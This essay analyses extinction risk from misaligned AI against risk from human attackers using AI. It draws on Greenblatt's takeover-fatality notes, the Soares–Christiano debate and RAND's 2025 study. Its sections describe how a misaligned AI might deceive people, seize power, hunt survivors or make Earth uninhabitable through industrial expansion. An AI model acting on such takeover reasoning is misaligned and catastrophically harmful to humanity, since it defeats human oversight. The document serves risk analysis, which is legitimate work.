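# Could human attackers using AI threaten extinction the way a misaligned AI might?

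## The survivor argument and what it takes to kill everyone

Human extinction is the death of every member of the species, whether in one event or through a collapse from which the last survivors never recover. Researchers study asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and, increasingly, artificial intelligence as possible causes. Many of them put AI at the top of the list, and one reason is that a hostile AI could search for the people who survived a first disaster. A virus runs out of people to infect and a nuclear war runs out of warheads, so any survivors can start again. This is the survivor argument, and the difference it identifies between AI and threats that do not pursue anyone is the survivor asymmetry.

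Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gave a short version of this argument when a reader asked whether AI posed a greater risk than something like an engineered pandemic. Soares answered that wiping out humanity is "tricky" unless something is optimising for exactly that, so nuclear war, climate change and very bad natural pandemics look like global catastrophes at most. A pandemic engineered to kill everyone is an exception, and Soares allowed that making one might even be easier than building an AI with general human-level abilities. But such projects don't attract vast resources, while companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI. Soares sees the remaining human threat as the remote possibility of a large, competent, state-funded "death-cult" that manages to stay secret. He expects advanced AI to lead to disaster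 by default, because human extinction would be a useful step towards almost any goal it might end up with.

Soares argues that only something that aims at extinction is likely to cause it, and that far more money is going into machines that might acquire that aim than into people who already have it. The first claim applies to people as well as machines. The death cult seems the lesser danger in this argument because it is rare, and Soares does not say that it would fail.

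Other versions of the argument put more weight on the AI hunting down survivors. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, an AI kills most of humanity and drones then kill the few people left in bunkers and on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes the passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, describes how people in remote places could also die as a side effect, even if, as some forecasters object, the AI had no reason to pursue them. An AI in uncontested control of the world could expand its industry until factories and waste heat left nowhere fit to live. The argument also has support from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Snyder-Beattie writes in *How I think about catastrophic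 biological risk part I* (2026) that biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, but finds the indirect routes harder to rule out, especially those that involve an AI takeover.

### What counts as extinction, and who is attacking

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without extinction. For example, an AI could keep ten million people in permanent captivity, or a plague could leave survivors who live on as farmers but are too few ever to rebuild an industrial society. Michelle Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that people who work on the very long-run future now give more of their attention to existential risks from AI that don't involve extinction. The survivor argument is only about extinction, and an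 attacker who fails to cause it can still do permanent damage.

Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, while misuse means that people deliberately use an AI to do harm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls these two fears "machines with agency" and "humans with superpowers". Nearly everyone who makes the survivor argument is concerned with misalignment.

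### Five conditions for killing everyone

To kill everyone by pursuit, an attacker of either kind would need five things, which together make up its extinction profile:

1. an aim that leaves no room for survivors;
2. staying power, so that it still functions after the society around it has collapsed;
3. search, meaning the ability to find survivors and to change methods when they adapt;
4. reach, the physical means of getting at them wherever they are;
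5. no opponent of equal strength.

Pursuit matters because there are few other ways to reach everyone. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020) reason that a catastrophe that kills everyone directly must somehow reach everyone. It can be present everywhere people could be, like the radiation from a gamma-ray burst, or people can carry it with them, like an infection, which makes it a vector risk. Anything else would need extraordinary luck unless there are "deliberate actors trying to reach everybody", a case they call agency risk. Unlike radiation or germs, a deliberate actor can work out in advance how people plan to survive, and respond.

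An AI might be willing to kill everyone without hating people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives several reasons why an AI might kill people, and in one of them they die because keeping them alive through a huge industrial expansion would take more resources than the AI is willing to use. Human attackers are less likely to be willing to kill everyone, because a ruler or sect that wants to control the world afterward wants some people to survive. Only an omnicidal actor, a person or group that wants every human dead, fully meets this condition.

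Human attackers would have to sustain their attack to kill everyone, which is easy to overlook. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez thought it unlikely that the survivors of a catastrophe would finish one another off with weapons of mass destruction. People who can barely feed themselves would struggle to use such weapons, and they could not target small groups all over the world one at a time. Attackers who survived their own first strike would be in much the same position, because they need food, fuel and spare parts, and a successful strike would wreck the economy that supplies them.

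Search and reach are separate abilities, since an attacker could know that a submarine crew is alive somewhere in the Pacific and still be unable to kill it. The AISafety.info explainer assumes that its AI has already won and so faces no opponents. It counts an AI that "is stopped partway through" among the ways people might survive. An attacker who met the other four conditions could still lose to an opponent, such as an army or another AI.

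### The arithmetic of finishing

The risk from any one kind of attacker is a product of three factors:

extinction risk = chance of attempt × chance of mass death × completion probability

Completion probability is the chance that humanity dies out, given that an attack has killed most people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use nearly the same product, p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a threat gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. The main difference is in the first factor, since the chance of attempt includes plots that the police break up and c does not.

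Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total risk. Take two invented threats, each with a 1% chance of being attempted this century and a 10% chance that the attempt kills most people. If the first then has a 1% chance of killing the survivors too, and the second a 50% chance, the extinction risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000. This fiftyfold difference is the survivor asymmetry. The two risks would be equal if the first threat were fifty times as likely to be attempted as the second.

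The number of willing humans also matters. In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, Snyder-Beattie argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Snyder-Beattie treats AIs acting on their own as a separate category that might end up outweighing all the human ones. However, the number of people who would want to kill everyone must be smaller than the number who would want to do something terrible.

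Forecasters have estimated something close to completion probability. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, about disasters up to 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave catastrophe a 20% chance and extinction 6%, while the median superforecaster gave them 9% and 1%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the experts expected about three catastrophes in ten to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in nine. These ratios start from a much smaller disaster than the death of most people. Scott Alexander stresses in *The Extinction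 Tournament* that the 5,000 mark is hard to reach, because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the winter that followed. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND nevertheless wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that it was "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone.

Suppose a first strike kills 99.99% of 8 billion people, leaving 800,000. To get below 5,000, the attacker has to kill 99.4% of the survivors. If each further round of killing gets 90% of the people still alive, the number falls to 80,000, then 8,000, then 800, so the attacker needs three rounds. If each round has an even chance of succeeding, the attacker has a one in eight chance of completing all three.

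Counted this way, the first strike is a smaller part of causing extinction than it seems. Killing 99.99% of people is equivalent to four rounds that each kill 90% of those still alive, and getting from 8 billion people to the tournament's threshold takes seven. A strike that killed 90% of humanity would be by far the worst thing that had ever happened, but it would leave six more rounds, and the same attacker would get through all six one time in 64.

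The one-in-eight figure wrongly treats the rounds as independent. The people still alive after the first 99.99% had died would be those the cause of death could not reach, such as islanders, submarine crews, people with shelters and stored food, and people who saw trouble coming and kept away from everybody else. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places best withstand global catastrophes, finds that isolation and self-sufficiency are among the advantages that recur most often across different kinds of disaster. Survivors would tend to have both, and by then they would also be wary.

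Another invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose nine in ten of the 800,000 are exposed and the rest are well hidden, and the attacker's method kills 99% of the exposed and 10% of the hidden. The first round kills 90%, as planned. But about nine in ten of the 79,000 survivors are hidden, so the next round kills only 18%, and the one after that about 10%. An attacker who never changed method would need 27 rounds to get below 5,000. This is why the search condition includes the ability to adapt.

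Dependence between rounds can also help the attacker. An attacker that has completed one round has shown that its methods work, and in the next it faces fewer people with fewer resources. In the extreme case, any attacker that can complete one round can complete them all. A 50% chance of completing the first round is then a 50% chance of completing every round, four times what it would be if each round were an independent coin toss. A highly capable attacker that pursues survivors would be close to this extreme, while a group repeating the one method that worked would be close to the opposite one.

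### How few people could recover

An attacker may not have to find and kill every survivor, because very small populations can die out on their own. Rodriguez considered how likely collapse was to lead to extinction within about a generation in three cases. Rodriguez thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died and infrastructure stayed intact, very unlikely if 90% died with widespread damage and something like a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 survivors. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

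The genetic minimum is much lower. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet, at between 100 and 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and notes that the 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. A few thousand survivors would be in more danger from failed harvests and bad luck than from a lack of genetic diversity. The attacker in the illustration might therefore not need a third round. Two rounds, which the attacker has a one in four chance of managing, would bring the population to 8,000, where Rodriguez already expects extinction to be more likely than not.

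Rodriguez's confidence about larger numbers depends heavily on survivors being scattered. Suppose the 800,000 survivors are split into 800 groups of 1,000, each with an independent 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is then 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it rises to 45%. But Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups of that size and would go no higher than 90%, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

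It's reasonable to assume that the groups' fates are independent when the threat is drought or hurricanes, but much less so when it's an attacker that pursues every group and learns from each one. If the 99% were the chance that a single attacker could find and kill every group, the groups would live or die together, and the risk of extinction would be 99% instead of 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez warns that correlated fates would make the calculation too optimistic, but the examples given, such as a shared nuclear winter and shared psychological shock, would link the groups' fates far less tightly than an attacker would.

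Pursuit would also hinder recovery. If survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez expects enough of them to manage it, helped by salvaged radios and fires on high ground, but people who know that something is hunting them will not light such fires. Rodriguez names mutual avoidance as a main uncertainty and expects it to fade within years or decades, as diseases die out and the benefits of living in larger groups outweigh fear. Under pursuit, survivors would have good reason to keep avoiding each other for as long as the pursuer lasted. The estimates are rough even without pursuit. Rodriguez reports spending an hour researching whether scattered groups would fall below a viable size, and calls the whole study a first step.

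This arithmetic holds for any kind of pursuer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise define agency risk so that the actors could be humans, machines or even aliens. Yet in their worked examples, they class terrorists who release an engineered pandemic as a vector risk, and the only agency risk is an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with it. The difference is that the terrorists do nothing more after the release. If they had the means to pursue survivors, they would belong in the same category as the AI.

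*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* points the same way. It estimates the total chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at about 12%, with half of that from cases in which nobody loses control of the AI. It also estimates that catastrophes with and without loss of control are about equally likely to become existential. But existential catastrophes include outcomes in which billions of people survive, so these estimates leave the question of extinction open. Human attackers have so far lacked most of the persistence, search ability and reach needed to pursue survivors, and capable AI might supply some of each. It is therefore unclear whether the survivor asymmetry is specific to AI or applies to any attacker able to pursue survivors.

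## A misaligned AI after a takeover

People usually imagine the pursuer as a misaligned AI that has already taken over. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examined this case in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, which excludes cases where they gain it from people through deals that the AIs mostly honour. He sees three main ways that people might then die.

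The AIs might kill people to gain or keep power. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would have less chance of winning any other way, and failed attempts could also kill many. People might also die as a side effect of industrial expansion, if the AIs' factories and power plants ruined the places where people live. Or the AIs might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to death. Greenblatt thinks this last possibility is unlikely. Humans feature heavily in an AI's training, so it could end up with odd preferences about them, but an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on aims less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

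### Killing for power

An AI that seeks power would resist people's attempts to stop it, unlike most dangerous technologies. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but can't plan a way past the people containing it. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is also passive. Carlsmith allows that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they copy themselves well, but they can't plan either. An AI that malfunctioned without seeking power could still do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how that harm would reach an existential scale, because the AI wouldn't fight attempts to stop it.

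Much of this is also true of human enemies, who hide, adapt and look for weak points too. The main advantages Carlsmith's AI has over a human army are physical. It can keep backup copies of itself, a biological weapon that kills people doesn't harm it, and its enemies may have no target for a retaliatory strike. People have the advantage that the world's infrastructure was built for them.

Carlsmith also describes an outcome short of extinction, in which nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Carlsmith counts this as an existential catastrophe and put the chance of it happening by 2070 at 5%, later raising the estimate to more than 10%.

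The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether AIs would seek power on this scale. Power would help with almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue it whatever the consequences. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI could be misaligned merely because it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Thorstad concludes that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known mathematical theorem shows that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

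Some of Thorstad's evidence is thin. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and its answer was no. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is a poor guide to what a far more capable system would do if it could gain real power. Even if this evidence were stronger, Thorstad's objection would mostly affect the chance of an attempt. It is less reassuring about what happens after a takeover, because any scruples the AI had were too weak to stop it from taking over.

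### Industrial expansion

An AI's industrial expansion could kill any survivors without the AI having to pursue them. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* compares a superintelligence in control of the world to a technological civilisation, whose reach isn't limited by a blast radius and which antibodies can't stop. Besides building over the land and scorching it with waste heat, the AI might capture all the sun's energy, or cool the planet to near absolute zero to make its computers more efficient. It wouldn't need to know that anyone lived in a particular valley, because the valley would become uninhabitable along with everywhere else.

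If an expanding AI economy overheated the whole planet, scattered groups would no longer have separate chances of surviving, which would remove the main obstacle to killing the last people. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, such an economy is closer to a gamma-ray burst than to an agent hunting down survivors, even though an agent is behind it.

Almost all the energy that a civilisation uses ends up as heat, whatever its source. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grows by about 1% a year, the planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. That growth would multiply energy use by about 21,000, or between 14 and 15 doublings. From a similar starting point, an economy whose energy use doubled every year would reach that level in under 15 years, and one whose energy use doubled every month would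 take little more than a year. Whether any economy could grow that fast is a separate question.

An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its industry into space, but that might not save anyone. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to surround the sun with solar collectors, which would leave the Earth dark unless the AI deliberately kept it lit. To keep it lit, a gap in the collectors would have to follow the planet around its orbit, and the collectors' own infrared radiation would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

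Before it could do any of this, the AI would need an economy that runs without people. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. It would need robots to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into chips and put up buildings to house the chips. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy themselves.

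Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the question with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an almost self-sufficient AI would need. Cotra suggests that it might get by with thousands, including unskilled workers who wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks a society run that way would take tens of millions, because people would have to work in mines and climb telephone poles, and much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running exists only in the heads of its staff. If Lee is right, an AI could rule the world for decades and still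 have a practical reason to keep tens of millions of people alive.

People might build most of this economy themselves before any AI seized it. Introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, Rodriguez notes that whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

### What it would cost to spare people

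Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of that chance, killing for power for about 5, and AIs that want people dead for 4. These don't sum to 25 because the numbers are rough. Greenblatt describes the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative. On these figures, about 60% of the extinction risk after a takeover comes from industrial expansion, which doesn't require AIs to hunt people down.

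Keeping people alive would take very few resources, which is why the estimate isn't higher. Greenblatt thinks that sparing them would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would take more resources than moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth.

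An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore let them live. It might pick up some concern for them in training, or someone else might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. The offer could come from aliens it met later, or through acausal trade, a kind of bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that ensuring human survival would take few resources, provided the AI is aligned enough to prefer it when it takes almost none. It compares the AI to people who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and would probably not want to let it die.

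Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least this slight motivation, and a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that slight concern exists and saves people from industrial expansion. It could fail for several reasons:

- The AI is impatient, so that even a month's delay costs it much more than a millionth of what it values.
- Several AIs are racing each other to expand and can't coordinate, and any AI that spared people would lose a substantial share of its resources.
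- The AI never gets around to it. Human organisations are bad at acting on tiny, cheap priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI might be too.

Slight concern for people would do little to stop an AI that needed to kill them to win, or one that wanted them dead. Such an AI would hold back only if it cared about them a great deal.

Greenblatt's figures also imply a rough probability that a disaster which kills a high fraction of people would kill everyone. Industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people and a 15% chance of killing everyone, so the probability is about 60%. For AIs that want people dead, the chances are 8% and 4%, so it is about 50%.

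When an AI kills most people to gain power, extinction seems to follow much less often. Setting aside worlds where expansion has already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects killing for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. If each disaster that left survivors killed between 60% and 80% of people, only about one in eight to one in six of the disasters that killed most people would end in extinction. This makes sense because an AI that kills for power can stop once it is secure. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help the AI, for example by letting it keep human allies while it still needed them.

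### Soares's case and the replies

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would drive them extinct. It would take Earth's energy even though space holds far more, because it could take both. It would burn plants and animals for fuel as long as this yielded more energy than it used, and people would freeze anyway if it blocked out the sun. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car and which survive because some people like having them around.

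Soares also argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might seriously rival the first. It would be easier to kill them than to watch them forever. This is the best reason for an AI to pursue survivors after it has won, since even people who pose no threat today might have descendants who do. But it is a weak reason to hunt down a few fishing families, because they would be generations away from making a computer.

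Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that an AI takeover was "reasonably likely" to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He also thought Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance wasn't 1%. He estimated that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well.

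Christiano thought the most likely cause of extinction was a war between powerful AIs. A lead of a few days would barely change the total resources the AIs could reach, but it could decide which AI got them. His other main worries were weak AIs that killed people during a takeover, and AIs with unhelpful preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought extinction from pure indifference was possible, but less likely than any of these. In response to the point about rivals, another commenter said that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

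Soares replied that the essay was meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do, not whether AIs would be indifferent. Soares didn't expect long wars over resources, because a single AI could probably gain a decisive advantage quickly. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the book's supplement, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to edit people, just as people who love nature might still want to edit out the mosquitoes that kill children.

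The disagreement is largely about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. Greenblatt and Christiano have in mind an AI that sets aside a small share of its resources for minor concerns, as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that keeping 8 billion people alive would take only 800 gigawatts, but argue that an AI would use the power this way only if it preferred the result to everything else it could do with that power. By the same logic, if saving humanity took a billionth of the reachable universe, which might be an entire galaxy, an AI with only a mild preference for people would rather have the galaxy.

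It isn't clear which kind of AI is more likely. Systems that learn from human writing may well pick up a mixture of motives, which supports Greenblatt and Christiano's view. But an AI that takes over has already ignored what people want on a vast scale, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's. The supplement's claim that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival is too confident, given how much depends on an AI's unknown motives. Greenblatt's 25% is more defensible, though still a guess. So a human attacker would not have to be certain of killing everyone to be as dangerous as a misaligned AI that had taken over.

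### Pursuit and the economy behind it

A misaligned AI would meet the five conditions in different ways depending on whether it pursued people or merely expanded its industry.

| Condition | Pursuit | Industrial expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Strong if the AI wants everyone dead, weaker if it kills only for power | No wish to kill needed, only too little concern to spare people |
| Staying power | Yes, once machines can run the economy | Yes, once machines can run the economy |
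| Search | Essential, and probably strong | Unnecessary |
| Reach | Needs machines or weapons that can get to every refuge | Comes with growth, as the whole planet becomes uninhabitable |
| No equal opponent | Yes after a complete takeover, but not during the fight for power | Yes for a single AI, while rival AIs might make expansion deadlier |

Only the AI's ability to search for survivors comes purely from skill at pursuit. Its staying power comes from an economy that doesn't need people. That economy also provides much of its reach, because it would build and repair the machines that went after survivors. The AI has no equal opponent because it has already won. An AI that was very good at finding people but still relied on human power-plant workers would have to stop short of killing everyone, or it would shut down soon after those workers died.

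A human attacker could use AI to search for survivors, and might one day own an economy that ran without workers. But industrial expansion that killed everyone would kill the attacker too. Even an attacker with a private refuge would need to keep it habitable, so anyone but an omnicidal actor would have to halt the expansion while there was still somewhere to live. The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate, 15 of the 25 percentage points, therefore has no close equivalent among human attackers who want to live. The smaller part, in which people die because someone is trying to kill them, could apply to human attackers as well as to a misaligned AI.

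## RAND's 2025 study of deliberate extinction attempts

In their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could. They considered only deliberate killing and left out industrial expansion.

Vermeer described the study's design in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are adaptable, numerous and spread across the planet, but they tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and worked out how an AI might exploit each of three dangers that many people regard as existential risks: nuclear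 war, pathogens and climate change.

A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. Finding none would support it only weakly, because an AI might use a fourth route the team hadn't thought of. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a route can be dangerous without anyone being able to show it would work. No method in this field is very strong, though. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, warns of deep uncertainty and methodological problems in studying the subject. Vermeer's team doubted that forecasts of AI extinction risk were much use to policymakers, and instead set out what an attempt would require.

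### Nuclear war, pathogens and climate

The RAND team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Nine countries together have just over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, there would be too few to target everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and they would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Other researchers are less confident that people would survive. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that names malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, but rates the likelihood of each as low.

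The team could not determine whether an attack with pathogens was likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that people facing such a disease would cut themselves off in isolated communities. Even if the first outbreak went as planned, the AI would still have to infect these communities or kill them in some other way.

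Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the team judged that deliberate heating on a large enough scale would be "a true extinction threat" and might refute their hypothesis. They added that it was unclear how AI would help. The route that looks most capable of killing everyone may therefore not require AI. The attacker would have to control a large chemical industry and hide both the production and its effects from the rest of the world. As with industrial expansion, nobody would have to hunt for survivors, and a human attacker would die too.

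These verdicts treat each route separately, but the authors acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine them. If a second method reached the people the first had missed, neither would have to be close to perfect. They also point out that a surviving population large enough to recover might still die out, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points make the nuclear verdict less reassuring. Nuclear weapons could fail to kill everyone and still be useful to an attacker who had another method.

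### What an AI would need

The authors conclude that extinction is not a plausible outcome of any of the three scenarios unless someone is trying to cause it. They list four things that an AI would need, and Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of them would fail:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch weapons or the plants that make chemicals. For physical work, the AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots.
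3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing until too late.
4. The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers.

The fourth requirement matters most after the first strike. As people died, the infrastructure that AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that still needed human technicians would therefore stop working at about the time it had to start attacking the isolated communities. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

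Three of RAND's requirements closely match conditions in the extinction profile. The objective matches "aim", physical control matches "reach", and independence from maintainers matches "staying power". RAND mentions search only in the pathogen scenario, as part of the follow-up. Instead of requiring that the attacker have no equal opponent, RAND requires deception, which lets an attacker avoid opponents rather than beat them.

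Deception is most useful before the first strike. Once billions of people were dying, the attacker would have to carry out its follow-up while any remaining governments and armies looked for the cause. Unless it could stay hidden throughout, it would also have to be stronger than anyone left who could fight back. RAND's four requirements are probably necessary for a deliberate attempt of this kind, but they may not be sufficient.

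RAND has since studied how governments might fight back. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines emergency measures such as shutting down the global internet. Such measures target an AI's machines and connections. They might deprive a human attacker of AI, but the attacker would still be at large.

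### The same list for a human attacker

An omnicidal attacker already has the objective of causing human extinction, which an AI would have to acquire somehow. The attacker needs only an AI that will comply. Keeping the objective may be harder, because killing the survivors could take years and the attacker might change their mind after watching most people die.

People also have an early physical advantage. They have hands, and unlike an AI, they don't need to pose as human to rent a building or take a job. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to inform the public about such risks, quotes a passage in which RAND's researchers thought it plausible that "a variety of human actors" could carry out an attack with a new pathogen in the future. If so, some people might be able to carry out the first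 attack before robots improve.

AI advice helps a small group less as the task grows. Such a group has no nuclear arsenal or chemical industry, and advice would not provide either one. To reach survivors on several continents and at sea, the group would need vehicles, fuel and crews, or machines that could replace them. A government already has much of this, so human attackers differ from one another on the second requirement at least as much as they differ from an AI.

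The third requirement applies to people too, because a human attacker has to recruit or trick helpers, and any of them might talk. If each member of a plot had an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a group of 20 would keep the secret about 36% of the time, and a group of three about 86% of the time. Using AI to do the work of the other 17 would more than double the plot's chance of staying secret, assuming that the AI never reports the plot and its developer never notices it.

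The biggest difference is in the fourth requirement, that an attacker both survive and operate. A person with a well, some land and a store of food can live for years after the power grid fails, while today's AI stops at once without electricity. But continuing a worldwide attack would be much harder than surviving, because someone living like that can't do much to a community on the other side of an ocean.

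An attacker who uses AI still needs food, shelter, medicine and probably helpers, and the AI also needs power, working computers and someone or something to repair them. If the computers fail, the attacker loses the planning and searching that made the follow-up possible. If the attacker dies, the campaign probably ends unless the AI can continue it alone. A misaligned AI with a self-sufficient robot economy only needs to maintain the machines.

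A stockpile would help the attacker for a while, but isolated communities would have their own stockpiles, and some could also farm or fish. The attacker would have to outlast them while also using supplies on the search. A group with a year's food and fuel might do terrible damage in that year, but a community with two years' food could wait until the group ran out. To last longer, the attacker would need an economy that still worked after nearly everyone else had died, and no private group has ever had one.

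Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. Vermeer suggests reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Each of these three measures would make the second requirement harder to meet, whether the attackers were human or a misaligned AI.

### Control first, killing later

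The Existential Risk Observatory argued that RAND had studied the wrong sequence of events. It said an AI would have no reason to limit itself to three routes, and that trying to guess the plans of something far smarter than oneself was "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology". More importantly, it argued, a conqueror doesn't start by killing everybody. For example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory said that once an AI "or AI-led team" was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

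The reply overstates the study's scepticism. It says RAND considered extinction highly unlikely by all three routes, but RAND left the question open for pathogens and called deliberate heating a true extinction threat. The reply is right that RAND assumed an attacker who had to overcome the world's defences and kill people at the same time. An attacker who had already won would meet the second requirement almost automatically and have much less need to hide.

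In the comments on the reply, a user named JanJoar objected that the Observatory relied on too many assumptions. JanJoar argued that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that the obvious way to refute RAND was to name a strategy that would work. JanJoar also thought the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction, and losing control of an AI would not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. But JanJoar agreed with the Observatory that RAND had probably exaggerated how much robots still needed to improve.

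The answer to JanJoar was that control does make killing easier. Whoever has sovereignty over a population can by definition do whatever they want with it, including ordering some people to kill the others. Past genocides needed only simple weapons. An AI that kept control would also have no need to hurry, since it would have billions of years.

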